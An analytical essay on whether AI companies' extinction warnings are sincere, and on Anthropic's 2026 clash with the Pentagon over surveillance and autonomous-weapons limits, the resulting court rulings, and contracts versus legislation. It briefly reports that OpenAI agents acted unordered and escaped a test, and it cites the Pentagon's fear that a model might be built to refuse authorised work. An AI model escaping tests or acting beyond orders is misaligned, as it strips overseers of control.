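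Many people without a model to sell give the same warning. Academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as well as executives. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, left Google in 2023, mainly so that he could speak freely. His agreement is better evidence than another executive's would be. But other experts, such as Yann LeCun, disagree with him so much that, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

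The companies' defenders can also argue that fear of AI has been bad for business. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults held that view and only 8% said development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* cites a Gallup finding that only 22% of Generation Z are excited about AI, and reports that opponents and officials blocked or delayed 48 datacentre projects in 2025, together worth more than $150 billion.

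Polls like these don't show that the companies' warnings caused the hostility. People may dislike AI because of its effect on their jobs, their electricity bills or their children's homework. Public dislike may also matter less to Anthropic than to a company that depends on consumers, because Anthropic's early success came largely from selling to businesses. A manager who worries about extinction may still buy a model that saves money. But a public this worried is more likely to demand regulation, which makes the warnings a strange choice if the companies' only aim is to avoid it.

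### Telling sincerity from strategy

Having a motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. The same applies to the critics. Altman competes with Anthropic and Sacks is a venture capitalist, but neither fact refutes what they say.

A motive makes a company's warning less informative, because the company might have issued it even if the danger weren't real. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and that a company with much to gain would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 80% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, hearing the warning should raise that person's estimate only to about 22%.

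Suppose a company makes a sacrifice that it would make half the time if the danger were real and a tenth of the time otherwise. A reader who had put the probability of real danger at 20% should raise it to about 56%. Sacrifices are therefore more convincing than essays, provided the people making them are in a position to know about the danger.

| Act | What it cost | Why it is imperfect evidence |
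|---|---|---|
| Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public | Sales | It also brought publicity |
| Anthropic supported SB 53 | New legal duties | It already published a safety framework |
| OpenAI paused training | Time against competitors | Outsiders don't know how long it lasted |
| Anthropic delayed its next model | At least six weeks in a close race | It can end the delay whenever it likes |
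| Coxon resigned before receiving his shares | Probably a great deal of money | He was protesting against his employer |

These acts make it hard to believe that the warnings are only marketing. They better fit a mixed explanation, in which executives fear the technology, want to profit from it, and prefer the safety measures that burden them least. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause also fits this explanation.

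A company's motives matter less when outsiders can check its evidence. Nobody had to trust Anthropic about HAWK, for example, because anyone could run the attack. Warnings about unreleased models are the hardest to assess because only the company has the evidence.

A company's support for a binding rule is most convincing when the rule would hurt that company. Anthropic could offer this kind of support by backing a law that required more than it already does, and by continuing to back it as legislators made it stricter. A law requiring the waiting period Amodei has suggested would be one example, since that period would be much longer than the one his company is trying.

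## Military contracts and the charge of contradiction

In February 2026 Anthropic lost its contracts with the US military because it would not remove two limits on how the military could use its models. Giving up such a large customer is some evidence of sincerity, but the dispute also showed how much military work the company had already accepted. In response, some critics asked why a company that calls AI a threat to humanity was supplying it to an army, and others asked why it had refused a government's terms when it wants governments to control AI.

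### From pledges to contracts

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on software that analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. It dropped that promise in February 2025, along with a promise not to build AI for surveillance that violates international norms. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. By December 2024 it was working with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, on defences against drones.

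In November 2024, Anthropic partnered with Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, to offer its Claude models to the same customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, by March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations, which include breaking into an adversary's computers. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With both prohibitions in force, the Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance.

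In mid-2025 the Pentagon made agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI worth up to $200 million each. That is little money for companies that spend billions on computing, though early contracts can lead to larger ones.

### The argument from democratic defence

The companies justify this work by arguing that if AI is going to decide military power, democracies must have it. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries, and pointed out that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its own agreement, saying it wanted the country's defenders "to have the best tools". When Google dropped its weapons pledge, Demis Hassabis co-wrote a post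 arguing that democracies should lead in AI development.

"Dual use" here has its older meaning of civilian and military, whereas in the three-part argument it means beneficial and harmful. AI's promise in medicine therefore doesn't support the defence argument. A government that expected no cures from AI would have the same reason to want it for its army. Military use also isn't clearly a benefit or a harm, because software that finds targets faster helps the side that owns it and hurts the other.

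To justify a defence contract using the three claims, a company must also assume that AI gives a large military advantage, that autocracies will seek it whatever democracies do, and that a democracy will use it more justly than its enemies would. It must also assume that arming a government reduces the risk of defeat more than it increases the risk of accident or abuse. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability is good evidence of a military advantage. The assumption about just use is harder to defend, and Anthropic's own limits suggest that the company doesn't take it for granted.

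Even if all these premises are true, it follows only that democracies need suppliers, not that any particular company must be one. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon agreed with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX to put their technology on its classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). If Anthropic stays out, the Pentagon can use a competitor's model that is probably no more than a few months behind. Anthropic's refusal therefore does fairly little harm to American defence, but the same reasoning weakens the company's original case for volunteering.

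### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing wider use of Claude on a military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei objected to surveillance and autonomous weapons for different reasons. He thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. If the models improved, the objection to autonomous weapons might therefore no longer apply, but the legal gap on surveillance would become more serious.

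On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude was too risky to use and the second that it was too important to do without.

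Amodei refused on February 26. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's latest wording had "made virtually no progress" on either limit. But Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* cites a person familiar with the talks who said the Pentagon's offer included some language Anthropic had proposed. Both accounts could be true, since a contract can state a limit and then add an exception that makes the limit useless.

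The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. As worded, the ban would have covered a caterer that cooked for an army base and used Claude to plan its menus. His narrower formal letter, dated March 3, excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems.

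Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the label, was still negotiating. On March 4 he emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

In his memorandum, Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports, which Anthropic gave the court, that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the label, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude. A general might still reasonably worry about a supplier that asks such questions during an operation, but the court record does not show what the executive asked.

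### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. OpenAI listed three "red lines", two of which closely resemble Anthropic's limits, but accepted the phrase that Anthropic had rejected.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Many military uses, and more during the talks | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance |
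| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing of autonomous weapons |
| Other limit kept to the end | None | No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" |
| Control after delivery | None, and no sight of users' requests | OpenAI runs the safeguards and keeps its staff involved |

OpenAI argued that its approach was safer because it did not rely mainly on a written policy. It provides its models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone, and it runs and updates the safeguards itself. That is an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement, because a company needs to see how a customer uses its model to tell whether the customer is keeping a promise.

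But a filter can only stop what it can detect. An analyst might ask for a summary of 50 people's records, and the request wouldn't show that other analysts were working through the rest of the population. Keeping a model out of a drone also doesn't stop a model in a datacentre from choosing the drone's targets and sending them over a network.

The phrase "all lawful purposes" also rules out only what is already illegal. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that one kind of surveillance that worried Amodei is currently legal, and that OpenAI's contract apparently does not prevent it. It also says, tentatively, that autonomous weapons are governed by Pentagon policy rather than an act of Congress. If so, an official could change the rule without asking legislators.

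OpenAI says its contract guards against the Pentagon later loosening its surveillance and weapons rules. The contract refers to those rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to keep following the current versions. In *Perfectly Transparent*, drew337494 quotes this explanation but is uncertain about it. If the clause works as OpenAI describes, it protects against future changes in the rules but leaves existing gaps.

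After criticism, Altman said OpenAI had added stricter terms, including language that the company said would prevent domestic spying. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's changing explanations raised further doubts. In an internal memo, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just replaced Anthropic. OpenAI meanwhile told the government that it should not label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

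### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the label in two courts, and it sued in California and Washington on March 9. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. The judges, quoted by MeriTalk, compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the danger of judges managing military procurement during a conflict.

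The California case concerned a 2010 law about the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

Lin relied mainly on technical evidence that Anthropic cannot open, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and on the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government was also discussing collaboration with Anthropic on Mythos, which was odd if it feared sabotage. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier but could not punish Anthropic for its opinions.

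The ruling did not settle the matter, because the second label remained. In early September Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, as reported in the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

On September 25 the appeals court upheld that second label by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority disagreed, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or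 controlling something, even without a bad motive.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic had no hidden switch, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also found no retaliation because, in its view, Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

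Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts could both be right about the separate laws they were applying, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. They disagree more deeply about why Hegseth acted. His announcement attacked both Anthropic's terms and its "arrogance", so it gives each court's view some support. The majority's worry about future versions is a weaker reason to single out one company, since every supplier trains its new models. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical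 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but that description applies equally to OpenAI's models.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small sample. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and the label was still in force.

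### Arming a technology that might threaten humanity

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gave the fullest defence of Anthropic in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026). He answers critics who think the company offered the military too little, but not those who think it offered too much and argue that a technology that might destroy humanity should not go to an army at all.

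Fearing a technology is logically consistent with arming a government with it. Several governments have kept nuclear weapons for decades while believing that a nuclear war could end civilisation, because they thought disarming alone was more dangerous. A company can make the same argument about AI if it assumes that a democracy would be in greater danger without military AI than with it.

The nuclear comparison supports this premise less than it seems to. Unlike a warhead, which does nothing until someone launches it, an AI agent can act in ways that nobody ordered, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Inspectors can count warheads, but they would find it harder to verify a model's abilities, which satellites can't photograph. Each side would therefore know less about what it was deterring, and might be in danger from its own weapons as well as the enemy's.

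How serious the tension is depends on how the military uses the model. Using Claude to translate intercepted messages adds almost nothing to the risk of extinction. Letting it choose and attack targets, which Anthropic refused to allow, would connect an unreliable system to weapons.

Offensive hacking is the hardest use for Anthropic to defend. The company kept Mythos Preview from the public partly because of its hacking ability, yet its terms for military customers already allowed offensive cyber operations with other Claude models. A democratic army may be more responsible than a criminal gang, but it can still lose control of what it builds. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals using a method leaked from the US National Security Agency. An attack by an AI agent could spread in the same way, even if its intended target was lawful.

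Military work also conflicts with Amodei's later call to slow down. Armed forces want the newest models, and the appeals court sided with the Pentagon partly because the military could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". If a law on pacing exempted defence models, companies could continue the riskiest development under military contracts, where outside evaluators would have the most trouble seeing it. Amodei could remove this conflict by applying the same limits to military models, but he would then have to persuade the Pentagon to wait longer for new ones.

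### Wanting government control and resisting the government

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mocked people who had favoured government control of AI and were now, he wrote, "opposed to government control of AI". Wiblin, who has called for more oversight for years, answers that how a government uses its power matters as well as whether it has any. In his comparison, someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object if the chief closes them to collect bribes.

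An AI company can support government regulation and still refuse the Pentagon's request without logical contradiction. A regulator makes rules for everyone who builds a dangerous product, while the Pentagon was a customer asking one seller to drop its conditions. Similarly, a person can support government restaurant inspections without thinking that a restaurant must cater every minister's event.

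A tension remains, because Anthropic can't ask for public control and then accept only the decisions it agrees with. The powers Amodei wants to give an agency, including the power to block a training run, would also give a hostile administration a new way to punish a company. Most of this tension disappears if we add the premise that government control should work through general laws, with notice and a right to appeal. Anthropic acted consistently with that premise when it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. How it would respond to a law requiring it to serve the military is untested.

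Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made a different argument, according to Wiblin. Amodei has compared AI with nuclear weapons. Thompson argued that if the comparison is right, a private company that builds powerful AI is creating a source of power that could rival the US military, and no government will tolerate that. He concluded that Anthropic had to accept a subordinate position or expect the government to try to destroy it.

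Wiblin replies that Thompson moves from predicting what powerful governments do to suggesting that people should accept it. He also doubts that fear of private power explains this case. A government with that fear would have worried about every leading AI company, including OpenAI and xAI, despite the looser contract terms they were offering. It would presumably also have proposed laws and worked to stop China from stealing the models. Michael's "very close" email, which became public later, strengthens this reply, since a negotiator who feared a rival power would hardly have been so close to signing.

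Thompson's argument is stronger as a forecast about later systems. If a company had the equivalent of 50 million geniuses in a datacentre, a government would be foolish to leave them entirely in private hands, and Wiblin accepts that such power could justify some intervention. The companies rarely mention that their case for owning AI weakens as they argue more convincingly that it will decide the fate of nations.

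Wiblin said in March that it was too early to tell whether resistance was pointless. He was hopeful because legal analysts gave Anthropic a good chance in court and most of the technology industry opposed the label. Courts have since issued conflicting rulings, so it is still too early to say whether Anthropic was wrong to take up this fight.

### A private company and an elected government

Palmer Luckey, who founded Anduril, thinks the central question in the dispute is "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" He argues that even a harmless-looking condition, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. If a contract gives the supplier a say in those decisions, unelected executives help make military policy. Luckey sells weapons to the Pentagon and benefits when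 it trusts compliant suppliers, but his point about interpretation is sound.

The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, raised the same objection. In its statement, senior fellow Joel Thayer said that a company may decline the government's business but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

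Wiblin accepts that this could be a reasonable ground for ending the contract. But he thinks Luckey confuses democracy's requirement that elected leaders make decisions about national security with a requirement that every private person supply whatever those leaders demand, on the government's terms, or face ruin. He adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome limits that would also bind a less scrupulous successor.

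He is right that refusing to sell isn't the same as governing. A surgeon who declines to carry out executions doesn't control the criminal justice system. The argument for a right to refuse is strongest when the government can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. But if one company had the only model that could defend the country, its conditions of sale would begin to work like laws that nobody had voted for.

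Setting conditions after a sale is harder to justify than declining to sell, and the critics have some evidence on this point. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. An officer under attack should not have to wait for a technology executive to answer the phone. Lin pointed out that Anthropic was offering to relax a limit and had no technical means of enforcing its limits. Still, a clearer contract would have defined any emergency exception in advance.

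The Pentagon's response to OpenAI makes the complaint about a veto less convincing. OpenAI runs filters that could block a request and keeps its own staff involved, so it has more practical control over military use than Anthropic had. But it conceded the principle that the military may do anything lawful. Officials may have cared more about that principle than about who could interrupt an operation.

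Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported letting AI companies restrict military use of their tools as supported letting the military use them however it wants. The poll is evidence against claims that the public opposes Anthropic on this issue, but it doesn't establish that companies should have this power. The same people might object if an executive they disliked refused to let the army defend an ally.

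### Narrow limits and very large warnings

Amodei warns about engineered pandemics, AI systems that act against people, and governments that seize lasting power. By comparison, Anthropic's ban on two military uses looks small. Anthropic was willing to drop most of its other restrictions, and its surveillance limit protects only Americans, although people in other countries have as much reason to fear mass surveillance.

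The limit on weapons also allows uses that would trouble many people. Under a ban on fully autonomous attacks, a model could still select targets for an officer to approve. An officer who had to approve 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift would have about 29 seconds for each, so the approval would be little more than a formality.

This mismatch isn't a contradiction, because a customer's contract can do very little about most of the dangers Amodei describes. It could not have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping a test, and it won't stop a stranger from using another company's model to design a virus. But the two limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, closely fit his warning about governments that seize power, because he expects those governments to use both.

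Anthropic's position therefore makes sense if law and ordinary military discipline can handle the uses it allows. That is plausible for logistics or translating documents, but much less so for offensive hacking, where the company's own research shows how quickly AI is changing what attackers can do. Anthropic would contradict itself if it said that its two limits made military AI safe, but Amodei claimed only that AI can undermine democratic values in "a narrow set of cases". Still, people who saw only the public quarrel could easily have thought the two limits covered all the dangers.

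### Contracts as a substitute for law

Many of these difficulties arise because two parties to a contract were settling questions that affect everyone. A contract binds only those who sign it. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, whose systems it would deploy for "lawful operational use", as DW reported in May. A company's limits also end with its contract, so Anthropic's protections no longer applied to the Pentagon's systems once they lost Claude.

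Contracts are also easy to change and hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI and the Pentagon revised their agreement within days, in response to bad publicity. They could weaken it just as quickly, and the public might not find out. An American who suspected unlawful surveillance would usually have no right to sue for breach of a contract between a software company and the military. Anthropic could have sued over its own contract, but it had no direct way to see whether the Pentagon was complying.

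The September ruling further weakens such contracts. While it stands, a supplier that insists on a limit risks being excluded from military systems as a security threat, even if it acts openly and in good faith. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic cited this risk to other American companies in its request for a rehearing. Companies might still refuse to sell, but fewer are likely to sell with conditions.

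A law would avoid several of these problems. A congressional ban on fully autonomous weapons would apply whichever company's model the Pentagon used, and no executive would have to interpret it. Closing the gap in surveillance law would protect people from every agency the law covered. Both sides of the dispute have reason to want legislation. Thayer thinks those accountable to the public should set the terms of war, which supports legislation more than it supports leaving the rules to a department's internal policy. Amodei has written that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to governments or companies, and if he is right, an agreement between one government and one company is a poor safeguard.

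Congress may take years to legislate, or may decide to allow the uses that Anthropic refused. Until it acts, a supplier's terms may be the only written limit on some military uses of AI, so companies have good reason to keep insisting on them. But the Pentagon replaced Anthropic within hours, so such limits are likely to last only if several of the best suppliers insist on the same ones.
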